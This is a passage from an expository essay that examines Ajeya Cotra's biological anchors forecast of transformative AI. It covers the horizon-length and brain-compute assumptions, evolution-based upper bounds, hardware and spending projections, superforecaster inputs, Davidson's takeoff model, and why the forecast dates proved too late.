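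She told Filan that most criticism of the report was about the weights. Some people believed the lifetime anchor would be enough compute, and others believed nothing smaller than the evolution anchor would be. As a check, she tried giving every hypothesis equal weight and then using only the three neural network hypotheses. The median date stayed about the same both times, although equal weights noticeably changed the probability for the next five or ten years. Epoch AI's guide reports slightly different weights, with 15% on short horizons and 20% on long ones.

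One reader of the draft called it the best thing written about AI timelines, but thought the distribution should be substantially lower. The reader also defended the framework against people who think data, not computation, is the main obstacle. Those people could put more weight on very large requirements and then enter their own forecast of how fast the obstacle will shrink. This flexibility means that two people can use the method correctly and get very different answers.

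### Testing the horizon

When Cotra wrote, nobody had directly studied how the horizon affects training. Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, did so for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards for its actions. Their program saw a handwritten digit at each step and was immediately rewarded if it named the digit correctly. They varied the horizon from 1 to 256 steps, which changed how many guesses the learning algorithm credited for each reward. With a horizon of 1, only the guess that earned the reward got the credit, but with a horizon of 256, hundreds of unrelated guesses shared it, so the program needed more examples to learn what it had done right.

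The number of examples needed to reach 99% accuracy was close to a constant plus an amount proportional to the horizon, as Hilton and colleagues' theory predicted, though the fit was worse for short horizons and large networks. Cotra had assumed the number was simply proportional to the horizon. The constant matters most when the horizon is short. Suppose a task takes a million examples plus 10,000 for each step of horizon. Going from 1 step to 100 only doubles the requirement, but going from 10,000 steps to 100,000 multiplies it by almost ten. Hilton and colleagues concluded that their result "validates and refines" Cotra's analysis, but they didn't know whether any realistic task has a horizon long enough to make the constant negligible. Their test was also much simpler than a year of work, because it involved only 256 steps and each digit was independent of the program's earlier guesses,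 so the program never had to explore or plan.

Villalobos, a researcher at Epoch AI, doubted that forecasters could use horizon length to estimate the computation needed for transformative AI. In *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, he supposed that running a company might have a horizon eight orders of magnitude longer than balancing a pole by hand. Multiplying the computation by the same factor would probably give far too high an estimate, because somebody learning to run a company gets most of the useful feedback in much less than a year. Developers can also do most of the training on easier or shorter tasks and only a little on the long one. *Elastic Horizon* (2026) proposes a similar method for language models that carry out tasks, adjusting the length of the interactions to the model's current ability instead of always allowing the maximum.

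Villalobos also found that measured values of α varied widely between tasks. A reader asked whether this meant α could be anywhere from about 0.3 to 1.6, which would change the compute estimate by many orders of magnitude. Villalobos replied that the measurements were noisy and that he still thought it more likely than not that data should grow in proportion to parameters. He considered the horizon harder to estimate. He thought Cotra's broad spread of short, medium and long horizons was reasonable given this uncertainty, but suggested leaning towards the short end because researchers had often turned long tasks into short learning problems.

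Forecasters now use a similar term, "time horizon", to mean something else. METR, which evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon by how long the tasks it can complete would take a person. AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* quotes Cotra's definition and notes that it differs from the newer one. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, published in February 2026, treats the two definitions as the same. It argues that models had already mastered tasks that take people seconds and were moving on to tasks that take hours, so the short-horizon hypothesis was "ruled out".

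Cotra's horizon describes the feedback a model needs during training, not the length of the tasks it can do afterwards. A model that learned to do a day's work mostly by predicting the next word would be evidence for her short-horizon hypothesis. She told Filan that she would put much more weight on short horizons if a model learned hour-long puzzles with less compute than an hour-long horizon implied. The AI Futures Project guessed that about 90% of training consisted of predicting the next token. But developers have also begun to train models on the outcomes of longer tasks, so it is hard to say how much of the models' improvement came from short feedback.

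### Does the network have to be as large as a brain?

Cotra's result depends heavily on the estimate of the brain's computation, because training compute in her formula grows as *F*^1.8. If the brain does only 10^13 FLOP/s, the bottom of Carlsmith's range, the short-horizon median falls about 4,000-fold, to 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP. At the top of his range, 10^17 FLOP/s, the median rises to 4 × 10^34 FLOP.

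The number of parameters is also less certain than the computation. Cotra assumed the ratio typical of the networks of her time, but some designs use only a fraction of their parameters on each input, and others use the same parameters many times. Hilton and colleagues suggested that when designs differ this much, the FLOP in one pass might be a better measure of size. They also found that, for a given amount of training compute, the best network for a game was usually smaller than the best one for predicting text or images, sometimes by several orders of magnitude. They suspected this was because the games had longer horizons. For long tasks, a smaller network with more training might therefore do better than a brain-sized one.

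Developers already train small networks on more data than the 20-token rule recommends. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, LLaMA-3 8B, which has 8 billion parameters, was trained on about 1,900 tokens per parameter. The same computation could have trained a network of about 78 billion parameters at 20 tokens each. Developers do this because a small model is cheaper to run, which matters when it has many users. Extra data can make up for some of a network's small size, but if the 20-token rule is right, reaching the same performance this way takes more training computation.

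A transformative network could be far smaller than Cotra assumed if its design were much more efficient than the brain's. She considered one with about 10^12 parameters, running at 10^12 FLOP per subjective second, roughly GPT-3's rate. With a one-second horizon, her formula gives about 7 × 10^24 FLOP for training, only seven times the lifetime anchor. She thought such an efficient design unlikely, since engineers' designs in other fields seldom beat evolution's by so much. She also argued that her assumption about size fitted the abilities of existing models. It implied that the models of 2020 should be much less capable than mice and only a little more capable than bees, which didn't seem obviously wrong to her. But this is a weak test, because there is no agreed way to compare the abilities of language models and animals.

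## Is the computation done by evolution an upper bound?

Natural selection produced human intelligence without a designer, so engineers who did not know how to design an intelligent network could, in principle, find one by repeating evolution's search on a computer. If so, the total computation done by evolution is an upper bound on the training compute needed for transformative AI. Disputes about the bound concern what that total includes and whether the same process would succeed a second time.

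In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) distinguish this argument from a looser one, that if a blind process could produce intelligence, clever engineers probably can too. The looser argument gives no amount of computation and depends on how clever the engineers are. The bound requires assuming only that they can run an artificial form of natural selection on fast enough computers. Shulman and Bostrom cite a very rough estimate by the computer scientist Eric Baum that between 10^30 and 10^40 creatures have existed, but a bound on training compute has to count FLOP, as Cotra did.

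### Counting worms

Cotra multiplied three rough figures:

- The first animals with neurons lived about 600 million years ago, or roughly 10^16 seconds.
- About 10^21 animals were alive at any one time.
- The average animal's nervous system performed about 10^4 FLOP/s.

The product is 10^16 × 10^21 × 10^4 = 10^41 FLOP.

The second and third figures describe nematodes, the group of tiny roundworms that includes *C. elegans*. That worm has about 7,500 synapses, so 10^4 FLOP/s is roughly one FLOP per synapse per second. Estimates of the number of nematodes alive today range from 10^20 to 10^22.

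Worms contribute so much because there are so many of them. A human brain does about 10^11 times as much computation as a worm's nervous system, but there are more than 10^11 worms for every person. Seven billion human brains together perform about 7 × 10^24 FLOP/s, slightly less than the worms' 10^25. Before agriculture, there were fewer than ten million people, and their brains together did less than a thousandth as much computation as the worms. Humans have also existed for only a tiny part of those 600 million years, so they add almost nothing to the total.

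Insects might do an amount of computation comparable to that of the worms. Shulman and Bostrom supposed that each of the world's 10^19 insects has as many neurons as a fruit fly, about 10^5, which they considered a high estimate. That gives 10^24 insect neurons. If each did as much computation as a worm's neuron, about 33 FLOP/s, insects would perform 3 × 10^25 FLOP/s. Including them would raise Cotra's total to about 4 × 10^41 FLOP, which is a small change for an estimate this rough.

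Shulman and Bostrom's own calculation gives a much wider range, mainly because they considered very different models of a neuron. They rounded the number of neurons up to 10^25 to include other animals, and estimated that simulating a billion years of them in one year would take 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP/s, or about 3 × 10^38 to 3 × 10^51 FLOP in total. The bottom of the range looks too low, because their simplest models need about 1 FLOP/s per neuron, which gives 10^34 FLOP/s and a total of 3 × 10^41 FLOP, close to Cotra's figure. The top of the range assumes that engineers must simulate the electrical behaviour of every part of every neuron.

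Some discussions of Cotra's report quote her total as 10^43, but her factors multiply to 10^41. Another common figure, 10^45, comes from a separate calculation based on the Earth's energy supply.

### How wasteful was evolution?

A deliberate search for intelligence could probably use less computation than natural selection, which had no such goal. Cotra points out that animal populations are as large as their surroundings can support, which is probably far larger than an efficient search would need. Survival is also a noisy test of intelligence, because a clever animal can easily die of bad luck. Shulman and Bostrom add that much selection went into other things, such as the contest between immune systems and parasites, and that mutations keep recurring even though they have always been lethal. They thought that avoiding such waste might reduce the computation by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude,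 and found no good way to choose between these figures.

Cotra nevertheless left her estimate centred on 10^41. She called this "an easy fudge" to account for what the sum omits, including the forerunners of neurons and the DNA of early animals, which might take more computation to simulate than those animals' few neurons.

Machine learning already seems far more efficient than evolution at some tasks. At 10^25 FLOP/s, evolution did as much computation as AlphaStar's training in a hundredth of a second, and as much as Grok 4's in 50 seconds. If training were no more efficient than natural selection, neither system should be more capable than the first animals with neurons. The comparison overstates the efficiency of training language models, though, because they learn from text written by people whose brains had already evolved, so it is weak evidence about how much computation it takes to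 evolve intelligence from scratch.

### The cost of a world

Animals evolved in an environment that already existed, but engineers repeating evolution on a computer would have to simulate one. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, objected that the estimate counts only the computation done by neurons, and so could be too low by many orders of magnitude.

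Ahuja and Schmidt (2024), in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, tried to quantify this and other criticisms. They took two of Sempere's examples: a home computer that can run the video game Minecraft, at about 5 × 10^11 FLOP/s, and a supercomputer simulation of the atmosphere, at about 4 × 10^13 FLOP/s. Running either for a billion years would take at most about 10^30 FLOP, which is negligible compared with 10^41. But one home computer can't simulate surroundings for 10^21 animals, so these figures are little guide to how much computation would really be needed.

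A fairer test is to ask how detailed an environment engineers could simulate if they used as much computation for it as for the neurons, which would only double the total. The Earth's surface is about 5 × 10^14 square metres. Dividing 10^25 FLOP/s evenly across it gives each ten-metre square about 2 × 10^12 FLOP/s, four times the speed of the Minecraft computer. That might be enough detail for large animals, but it is only 10^4 FLOP/s per worm. If every worm needed its own Minecraft computer, the total would rise to 5 × 10^48 FLOP.

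The most extreme estimate that Ahuja and Schmidt found came from a blogger called Meandering Moose, who proposed simulating living things atom by atom. Ten billion people with 10^28 atoms each contain 10^38 atoms, and multiplying by a million to cover other life and the environment gives 10^44. At one FLOP per atom per second, simulating them for 10^16 seconds takes 10^60 FLOP. This is probably too low, because simulating each atom separately would miss their interactions.

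Shulman and Bostrom had considered the objection ten years before Sempere. They thought the best world for evolving intelligence was unlikely to be the one most like nature. Engineers could build a simple world that rewards abstract reasoning. Evolving robots in the real world would require no simulation, but at natural speed it might take millions of years. Cotra also expected environments to need much less computation than the agents in them, and she didn't assume that anyone would literally simulate worms. The same 10^41 FLOP could train a network about 100 times more computationally intensive than the brain-sized one in her central case.

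These replies make the estimate more believable as a guess but weaken it as an upper bound. We know from evolution that the Earth's environment was sufficient, but nobody has shown that a simpler one would be. Ahuja and Schmidt spent about 15 hours looking for the simplest sufficient environment. They gave up partly because any answer would depend on their guesses about what evolution could have done in a simpler world, whereas the anchor is appealing because it is based on what evolution actually did.

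In a review of Cotra's report, Jennifer Lin pointed out that engineers would also have to specify a range of possible designs that includes something like a brain. Brains have elaborate feedback connections and rewire themselves during life. Lin doubted that researchers knew how to describe a range that included such designs, let alone search it, a problem that faster computers would not fix.

### A limit from the Earth's energy

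Ege Erdil, a forecaster, avoided counting animals by starting from the energy the Earth receives from the sun. As Ahuja and Schmidt set out his calculation, the Earth absorbs and radiates about 4 × 10^24 joules a year. By Landauer's principle, that could erase at most about 10^47 bits a year at 3 kelvin, roughly the temperature of empty space. Erdil then reduced this by about 11 orders of magnitude:

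- The Earth's surface is near 300 kelvin, which makes each erasure 100 times more expensive.
- A FLOP probably took evolution 100 to 1,000 erasures.
- Real physical systems use 10,000 to 100,000 times more energy than Landauer's minimum.
- Evolution used perhaps a hundredth to a thousandth of the energy.

The result is about 10^36 FLOP a year, or 10^45 over a billion years. It is higher than Cotra's figure because Erdil wanted a safely large total and didn't try to isolate the computation done by neurons.

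Ahuja and Schmidt thought they could tighten this bound. They assumed that the human body does more computation per joule than the Earth does on average, and used the body's efficiency in place of Landauer's limit. This gave an upper limit of about 2 × 10^40 FLOP, a fifth of Cotra's figure, with a best guess near 2 × 10^37. Using only the energy consumed by the brain raised the upper limit to 6 × 10^40.

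This limit depends on biological estimates as well as physics. A body that uses 100 watts and performs 10^15 FLOP/s gets 10^13 FLOP from each joule. At that rate, all the energy the Earth absorbs in a billion years would yield 4 × 10^46 FLOP, about two million times this limit. The limit therefore depends on large further reductions. Some reduction is certainly right, since plants capture only a small part of the sunlight, animals eat only some of the plants, and nervous systems use only some of what animals eat. But the size of each reduction is a biological estimate, much like the number of worms.

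Energy also limits only the computation nature did. A computer might need much more computation to reproduce it, as in Carlsmith's example of the V100 chip. Ahuja and Schmidt acknowledged this and published their work as an unpolished draft. Their work is a useful check that Cotra's sum isn't wildly wrong, but it doesn't answer Sempere's objection.

### Was human intelligence a lucky accident?

All these totals assume that a second run of evolution would probably produce intelligence again. Shulman and Bostrom question how anyone could know this. Whether intelligence evolves on most planets with life or on one in 10^1000, everyone who wonders about the question lives on a planet where it evolved. Because of this observation selection effect, a bound based on one successful planet might leave out an enormous number of failures.

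Philosophers disagree about how to reason in such cases. Under the self-sampling assumption, people should reason as if they were picked at random from all observers of some kind. All evolved intelligent beings find that intelligence evolved on their planet, so this fact alone can't show whether it was easy. The self-indication assumption adds that, other things being equal, people should favour hypotheses on which more observers exist. It makes the first of the two cases 10^1000 times more likely than before, because that many more planets would have observers like us. Almost no biological evidence could outweigh that factor. Shulman and Bostrom recognised that some readers would object to settling a biological question this way, so they also looked for evidence that would count under the self-sampling assumption alone.

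The best evidence comes from other intelligent animals. The selection effect guarantees that every step needed for human intelligence happened among our ancestors, but not that similar abilities evolved anywhere else. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses evolved large nervous systems, good memories and the use of tools. Crows, which separated from our line about 300 million years ago, make tools, and one called Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food. Elephants separated from our line about 100 million years ago and may be comparable to great apes in intelligence. Getting from a simple nervous system to a fairly clever animal therefore doesn't seem to require extraordinary luck.

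Luck could still have played a part at two points. In slides on the same argument, Shulman suggested that the last step, from the level of a crow or chimpanzee to that of a human, might be hard, or that the common ancestor's brain might have been unusually easy to build on. All these animals inherited neurons, so their later success doesn't show that neurons were easy to evolve. The absence of a second human-level species doesn't prove that the last step was hard either, because the first such species may prevent others from evolving.

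The timing of evolution gives some further evidence. The physicist Brandon Carter defined a hard step as a necessary change that would normally take longer than a planet remains habitable. The chance that *n* hard steps all happen within a time *t* is roughly proportional to *t*^*n*. If the Earth is habitable for 5.5 billion years and intelligence took 4.4 billion, the chance of finishing this early, given that all the steps happened at all, is

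(4.4/5.5)^*n*,

which is 21% for seven steps and about 1% for 20. Hundreds of hard steps are therefore very unlikely. However, the formula limits only how many there were. One step could still have been improbable enough to ruin the bound. Ball (2025), in *We Might Not Be So Strange*, describes recent research arguing that the supposed hard steps may not have been so improbable, and that environmental conditions did much to set their timing.

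Erdil used the same model to estimate how much the selection effect should raise the computation. In *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor*, he noted that running evolution twice as long multiplies the chance of success by 2^*n*, where *n* is the number of hard steps, while running it on twice as many planets only doubles the chance. He took a chance of about one in 10^20 per planet from Robin Hanson's model of expanding alien civilisations. Evolution would then need to run about 10^(20/*n*) times longer to have a good chance of success. That is a factor of 100 with ten hard steps, about five million with three, and 10^20 with one.

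Ahuja and Schmidt summarised the correction as zero to six orders of magnitude, which would put the anchor between 10^41 and 10^47 FLOP. The correction could be zero because some of the luck may have come before nervous systems, for example in the origin of life, and engineers needn't repeat it. Erdil also thought that apes became humans too quickly for that to have been a hard step. But engineers have no simulated ape to start from, so they would still have to reproduce any improbable step that led to an ape's brain.

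### A trillion times more computing power

A lower ceiling comes from asking what engineers could build with a given amount of computation, whatever evolution needed. Kokotajlo (2021), in *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, imagines that computers suddenly become 12 orders of magnitude faster in 2016, with memory and bandwidth to match. DeepMind could then spend 10^35 FLOP on a system instead of the 10^23 it spent on AlphaStar. Kokotajlo, a forecaster trained in philosophy, described five things that researchers might build within five years:

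- OmegaStar is a brain-sized version of AlphaStar, trained on 30,000 video games and on predicting text, images and video.
- Amp(GPT-7) is a language model with 10^17 parameters. Many copies divide up tasks among themselves, and the best-performing arrangements survive over 50,000 generations.
- Crystal Nights is simulated evolution with shortcuts. It starts with large-brained animals, makes big brains cheap to feed, and gives out food for solving puzzles.
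- Skunkworks searches through engineering designs and tests them in very detailed simulations.
- Neuromorph starts from a scan of a human brain, fills in unknown details at random, and selects the versions that learn best.

Two of these still depend on biology. Crystal Nights would have to be a million times more efficient than evolution to fit within 10^35 FLOP. For Neuromorph, Kokotajlo used the Hodgkin–Huxley model of the neuron, which needs about 10^17 FLOP/s for a brain. Simulating a brain for a year therefore takes somewhat under 10^25 FLOP, so researchers could test 100,000 brains in each of 100,000 generations.

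Kokotajlo gave a 90% chance that at least one such project would produce transformative AI, and said he would have put it at 99% if he had ignored other people's doubts. Cotra's distribution implies about 50% for the same amount of computation, and Carlsmith gave 65%. Kokotajlo admitted that he had mostly described how each system would be trained and left readers to judge what it could do. His later list of ways the projects might fail began with the possibility that making networks larger would stop improving them. That would hurt both OmegaStar and Amp(GPT-7), so the five projects are less reassuring than five independent ones would be.

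Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected to Neuromorph using the example of the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons. Simulating those neurons for a day in each of 100 worms, over 100 generations, would take only 3 × 10^17 FLOP, or about $3 of computing. He asked why nobody had produced a convincing simulated worm if the method works for people. He expected researchers to find many details unspecified, such as how to connect the neurons and feed them information, and to run out of computation while trying the possibilities. Kokotajlo replied that he needed only a brain that learned something useful, not a faithful copy, and that worms are harder to simulate per neuron because their genes can specify every cell individually. He still gave Neuromorph a better than even chance, though he considered it the least promising of the five. Shah's objection is strong against Neuromorph but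 has little bearing on OmegaStar or Amp(GPT-7), which extend methods that already worked.

### What the ceilings exclude

| Ceiling | FLOP | Multiple of Grok 4's training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's projects | 10^35 | 2 × 10^8 |
| Energy at the body's efficiency (Ahuja and Schmidt) | 2 × 10^40 | 4 × 10^13 |
| Neurons over evolution (Cotra) | 10^41 | 2 × 10^14 |
| The Earth's energy (Erdil) | 10^45 | 2 × 10^18 |
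| Cotra's figure with the largest correction for luck | 10^47 | 2 × 10^20 |

If 10^41 FLOP is enough, this excludes only the last of Cotra's hypotheses, that the requirement is larger than any of her anchors. A ceiling of 10^35 would exclude much more, including typical values for the long-horizon hypothesis, whose median is 10^38. It would still allow the medians for the short and medium horizons, the genome anchor and the lifetime anchor. The lower ceiling is therefore more informative, but it depends on one forecaster's judgement of machines that nobody has built.

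Even a valid upper bound does not determine how far below it the requirement lies. Somebody who knew only that the requirement was between the 5 × 10^26 FLOP used to train Grok 4 and 10^41 FLOP might by default spread the probability evenly over those 14 orders of magnitude, giving each about 7%. Raising the bound to 10^47 would lower each order's share to 5%, and lowering it to 10^35 would raise the share to 12%. But a method that needs less computation than evolution did may have nothing in common with simulated evolution, in which case evolution's total is little help in estimating how much compute that method needs. Yudkowsky goes further and calls the figure irrelevant.

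## How were amounts of computation turned into dates?

Cotra's estimates of the training requirement centre on about 10^35 FLOP with 2020 methods. To turn them into dates, she forecast how cheap computation would become, how much somebody would pay for a single training run, and how fast better methods would lower the requirement. She spent far less time on these forecasts than on the requirement itself, and the least time on the forecast about methods.

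### Prices, budgets and methods

Cotra started from 10^17 FLOP per dollar in 2020. According to Rohin Shah's summary of her draft in the Alignment Newsletter, she expected the computation a dollar buys to double every two and a half years and level off by 2100 at about two million times its starting value.

The most expensive published training run she knew of, AlphaStar's, had cost around $1 million. She expected somebody to spend $1 billion on a run by 2025, and the highest spending to double every two years after that, reaching the low hundreds of billions by 2040. Large AI companies each held about $100 billion in cash and could borrow more. To set a ceiling, she estimated from the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme that a government could spend about 0.75% of GDP a year for four years. She raised this to 1% a year for five years because transformative AI would be worth more.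 If the whole project costs five times as much as its final training run, that run can cost at most 1% of one year's GDP.

The supply of computation is the amount a dollar buys multiplied by the budget. The table is based on a GDP of $21 trillion for the largest economy in 2020, growing 3% a year, and leaves out the gradual flattening of Cotra's curves.

| Year | FLOP per dollar | Largest budget for one run | FLOP available |
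|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 10^17 | $1 million | 10^23 |
| 2025 | 4 × 10^17 | $1 billion | 4 × 10^26 |
| 2040 | 2.6 × 10^19 | $180 billion | 5 × 10^30 |
| 2052 | 7 × 10^20 | $540 billion | 4 × 10^32 |

For algorithmic progress, Cotra relied mainly on a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. They retrained six image classifiers until each matched AlexNet, the best classifier of 2012. The newest, from 2019, needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. Cotra thought progress towards a transformative model would be slower. Researchers could work directly on reducing the computation needed to pass a well-defined image test, but they couldn't measure such reductions for a system that didn't exist yet. That system might also need separate advances in language, vision and movement.

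She therefore lengthened the halving time to between 2 and 3.5 years. She also capped the total gain, with a higher cap for larger requirements.

| Hypothesis | Requirement halves every | Largest total gain by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime anchor | 3.5 years | 100-fold |
| Short horizon | 3 years | 100-fold |
| Genome anchor | 3 years | 1,000-fold |
| Medium horizon | 2 years | 1,000-fold |
| Long horizon | 2 years | 10,000-fold |
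| Evolution anchor | 2 years | 100,000-fold |

Under the medium-horizon hypothesis, for example, the median requirement starts at 3 × 10^34 FLOP. It halves every two years until 2040, when it has fallen a thousandfold to 3 × 10^31 FLOP, and then stays there. Supply reaches that amount, and so meets the requirement, in about 2044.

### What the dates mean

Cotra combined all the hypotheses and estimated a probability of about 10% that enough computation would be available by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. These are probabilities that somebody could and would pay for the final training run. Transformative AI could come later if developers lacked suitable data or if research stalled. It could also come earlier, by a cheaper route or through a system that was superhuman at some tasks and poor at others. Cotra guessed that these considerations roughly cancelled out and rounded her median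 to 2050. She thought other reasonable choices of inputs could put the median between 2040 and 2080.

All the spread in Cotra's probabilities comes from uncertainty about how much computation is required, because she used a single forecast for the supply. Matthew Barnett criticised this in *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines*, and the AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn later similarly argued that the model was overconfident because it treated halving times as fixed numbers. If Cotra had allowed for faster and slower growth in the supply, she would have given more probability to both very early and very late dates.

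Astral Codex Ten recounts a more basic complaint from the blogger nostalgebraist, who thought the model was little more than the assumption that Moore's law would continue. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, but people also use the name loosely for the falling price of computation. If the price falls for long enough, somebody can eventually afford any amount of computation, even enough to rerun evolution.

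The later dates depend on a dollar buying more computation after 2025. If it bought no more than Cotra projected for that year, 1% of GDP in 2100, about $2.2 trillion, would buy 9 × 10^29 FLOP. Even with the largest gains she allowed for better methods, that would cover only the median requirements under the lifetime and short-horizon hypotheses.

Astral Codex Ten replies that continued hardware progress is one of many background assumptions, like no meteor hitting the Earth, and that the model is useful if one grants it. The comparison is too generous, since almost everyone expects chips to approach physical limits and almost nobody expects a meteor. Karnofsky gives Barnett a better answer in Cold Takes' *Replies to Ancient Tweets*. Cotra's report included a conservative case in which computation per dollar doubles only every three and a half years and rises at most ten-thousandfold. With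 several other cautious assumptions, this still gave a 50% chance by 2100. Slower hardware progress can therefore delay the median by decades, but by itself it doesn't push it beyond this century.

### The same model with a tournament's inputs

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on catastrophic risks with 169 participants. Eighty were superforecasters, people with unusually good records in earlier forecasting contests. Some questions resembled the inputs to Cotra's model, so Hadshar, in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, could put the answers into that model while keeping Cotra's distribution for the computation required.

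| | Cotra | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Price of computation halves every | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 |
| That cost doubles every | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Requirement halves every | 2–3.5 years | 1.6 years |
| Probability of enough computation by 2030 | 8% | 3% |
| By 2050 | 46% | 20% |
| By 2100 | 78% | 60% |

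The superforecasters' inputs moved the median date to about 2090, mostly because they expected spending to grow slowly. Spending of $35 million in 2024 that doubles every 8.4 years reaches about $300 million in 2050. Epoch AI has estimated that OpenAI spent $400 million on training GPT-4.5, which it released in 2025. By 2023, hardware prices and the cost of the largest training run had both already passed the tournament's forecasts for 2024. Hadshar found that some participants had used outdated prices and predicted that future computation would cost more than it already did.

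The superforecasters predicted algorithmic progress more accurately than Cotra, though their question was about image classification, where she also expected faster gains. When asked directly, they gave transformative AI a 3.75% chance by 2070, while the model gives about 35% with their inputs. The question set a high bar, a year in which the world economy grows by more than 15%, but that probably explains only part of the difference. Most of them would probably have rejected Cotra's account of how much computation is needed.

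### Cotra's revision

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (August 2022), Cotra moved her median for transformative AI to 2040, with a 15% chance by 2030 and 35% by 2036. She had previously pictured a model that could do nearly all the work of a remote employee, including science. She moved the date mainly because she now thought a model that could automate most AI research would be enough. AI researchers working ten times faster could do ten years' work in one, and then build the broader system.

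The lower bar also made short horizons more plausible. She had expected long training horizons mainly because a transformative model would have to learn unfamiliar skills efficiently. A model that wrote and tested code similar to its training data might speed up AI research even if it lacked that ability. She therefore gave more weight to the possibility that scaling up language models to roughly the size of a brain would mostly be enough.

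Cotra also corrected her hardware figures. Newer chips were about 2.5 times as powerful as the one she had used, large companies paid about 40% of the rental price, and training programs ran at about half of a chip's peak speed instead of a third. A dollar therefore bought nearly ten times as much computation in 2020 as she had assumed. At the rates in her model, a factor of ten moves the dates by only two or three years, so the other changes account for most of the shift. She also became less confident that anybody would spend $1 billion on a run by 2025. Her original projection for that year, 4 × 10^26 FLOP, ended up close to the computation used for Grok 4, partly because she had underestimated how much computation a dollar would buy but overestimated spending.

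Hoffmann and colleagues had just shown with Chinchilla how to train better models with the same computation. That should bring transformative AI closer, but it raised Cotra's estimate of the computation needed. She had fixed the network's size by comparison with the brain, and the new result showed that large networks benefit from more data. A reader objected in the comments that developers could still use the older training method, and that discovering a better one can't make the task harder. The objection is sound unless the network's size really is fixed, and nothing requires developers to build a network as large as a brain.

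### AI that speeds up AI research

Cotra treated prices and methods as trends that continue whatever happens in AI. Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, replaced the trends with an economic model in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023). In his model, money and researchers produce better chips and methods, and investors put in much more money once they see what AI can earn. AI systems then take over a growing share of the research.

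Davidson assumed that full automation needs 10^36 FLOP with 2022 methods, and that AI able to do 20% of the world's cognitive work, weighted by economic value, needs 10,000 times less. AI can speed up research before it can do all of it. If AI does 20% of research tasks and people spend their time on the other 80%, the work goes about 1/0.8, or 1.25, times as fast. If AI does 80%, the work goes about five times as fast. As the share rises, each step towards full automation takes less time. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* reports his estimate that going from 20% to 100% would take about three years.

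This feedback moved the median from the early 2050s to about 2043. Most of the ten-year difference comes from the period just before full automation, because AI contributes little to research until it can do a substantial part of the work.

### Why the dates came out late

By 2026 many forecasters expected human-level AI between the late 2020s and the 2040s, and Cotra's estimate of 2052 looked too late. Astral Codex Ten's retrospective attributes the error mainly to faster algorithmic progress than expected. Drawing on John Crox's review of Davidson's model and on data from Epoch AI, it reports that effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year, while Cotra and Davidson had expected 3.6-fold. Spending and hardware prices followed the forecasts fairly closely, but algorithmic efficiency improved threefold a year instead of 1.3-fold.

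The figure of 3.6 is doubtful, because the retrospective gives the same number for the actual growth of physical computation alone. *Takeoff speeds update* (Crox, 2025) puts the original rate in Davidson's model at about 2.5-fold and the observed rate at about 12-fold. Cotra's inputs for the years after 2025 also give about 2.5-fold, with budgets growing 1.41-fold, computation per dollar 1.32-fold and improvements in methods adding a factor of 1.22 to 1.41. Suppose a gap of eight orders of magnitude remains, for example from 10^27 to 10^35 FLOP.

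| Yearly growth of effective compute | Years to close the gap |
|---|---|
| 2.5-fold (Davidson's original model, according to Crox) | 20 |
| 3.6-fold (the expected rate, according to Astral Codex Ten) | 14 |
| 10.7-fold (the actual rate, according to Astral Codex Ten) | 8 |
| 12-fold (the actual rate, according to Crox) | 7 |

Astral Codex Ten concludes that correcting algorithmic progress alone would have brought Cotra's forecast very close to current ones, but this is true only if the correction also removes her limits on the total gain. In the medium-horizon example, methods that improve threefold a year reach the permitted thousandfold gain by 2026, but the lines still cross in 2044, because methods that improve more slowly would also have reached the limit by then. Without the limit, the lines cross in about 2032, when methods would have to be about 500,000 times as efficient as those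 of 2020. Cotra's limit therefore mattered as much as her rate of improvement, and nobody yet knows the real limit.

The retrospective also says that Davidson's model gives 2030 once Crox puts in the observed growth rates, but by Crox's own account, those rates alone move the model's central estimate only from about 2040 to late 2034. To get to about 2030, he also had to reduce the computation needed for full automation from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP, a factor of 5,000.

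He derived the lower requirement from what AI could already do. He judged that the best systems of late 2024, such as OpenAI's o1, could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, and he estimated their effective compute at 10^27 FLOP. In Davidson's model, going from 1% automation to 100% takes six orders of magnitude more effective compute. A system at 2.5% is a little over half an order of magnitude past the 1% level, which leaves about 5.4 to go. The requirement is therefore 10^27 × 10^5.4, or roughly 2 × 10^32 FLOP.

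Crox rightly considers this the more debatable of his two changes. He thought the true share could be anywhere from 1% to 10%, and he mainly cites software and research tests that took people minutes or hours. The six orders of magnitude are Davidson's judgement. With both changes, the model gives late 2028, and after allowing for slower growth in spending, Crox settled on a mean of 2030. His scenarios range from 2026 to the mid-2030s. With a few weeks of 2026 left, AI still can't do all economic tasks, so the earliest scenario is almost certainly wrong.

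A later model by Thomas Kwa, listed in METR's *Notes* (2026), has only eight parameters and predicts 99% automation of AI research around 2032. It is derived from the AI Futures Project's model, so its agreement with Crox is not strong independent confirmation.

### How fast do methods improve?

To measure algorithmic progress, researchers usually fix a level of performance and calculate how much less computation newer methods need to reach it. Astral Codex Ten reports that the result can vary by a factor of ten between easy and hard tasks. By this account, Cotra's estimate was wrong because matching AlexNet's performance was easy by 2020 and researchers had already found most of the savings.

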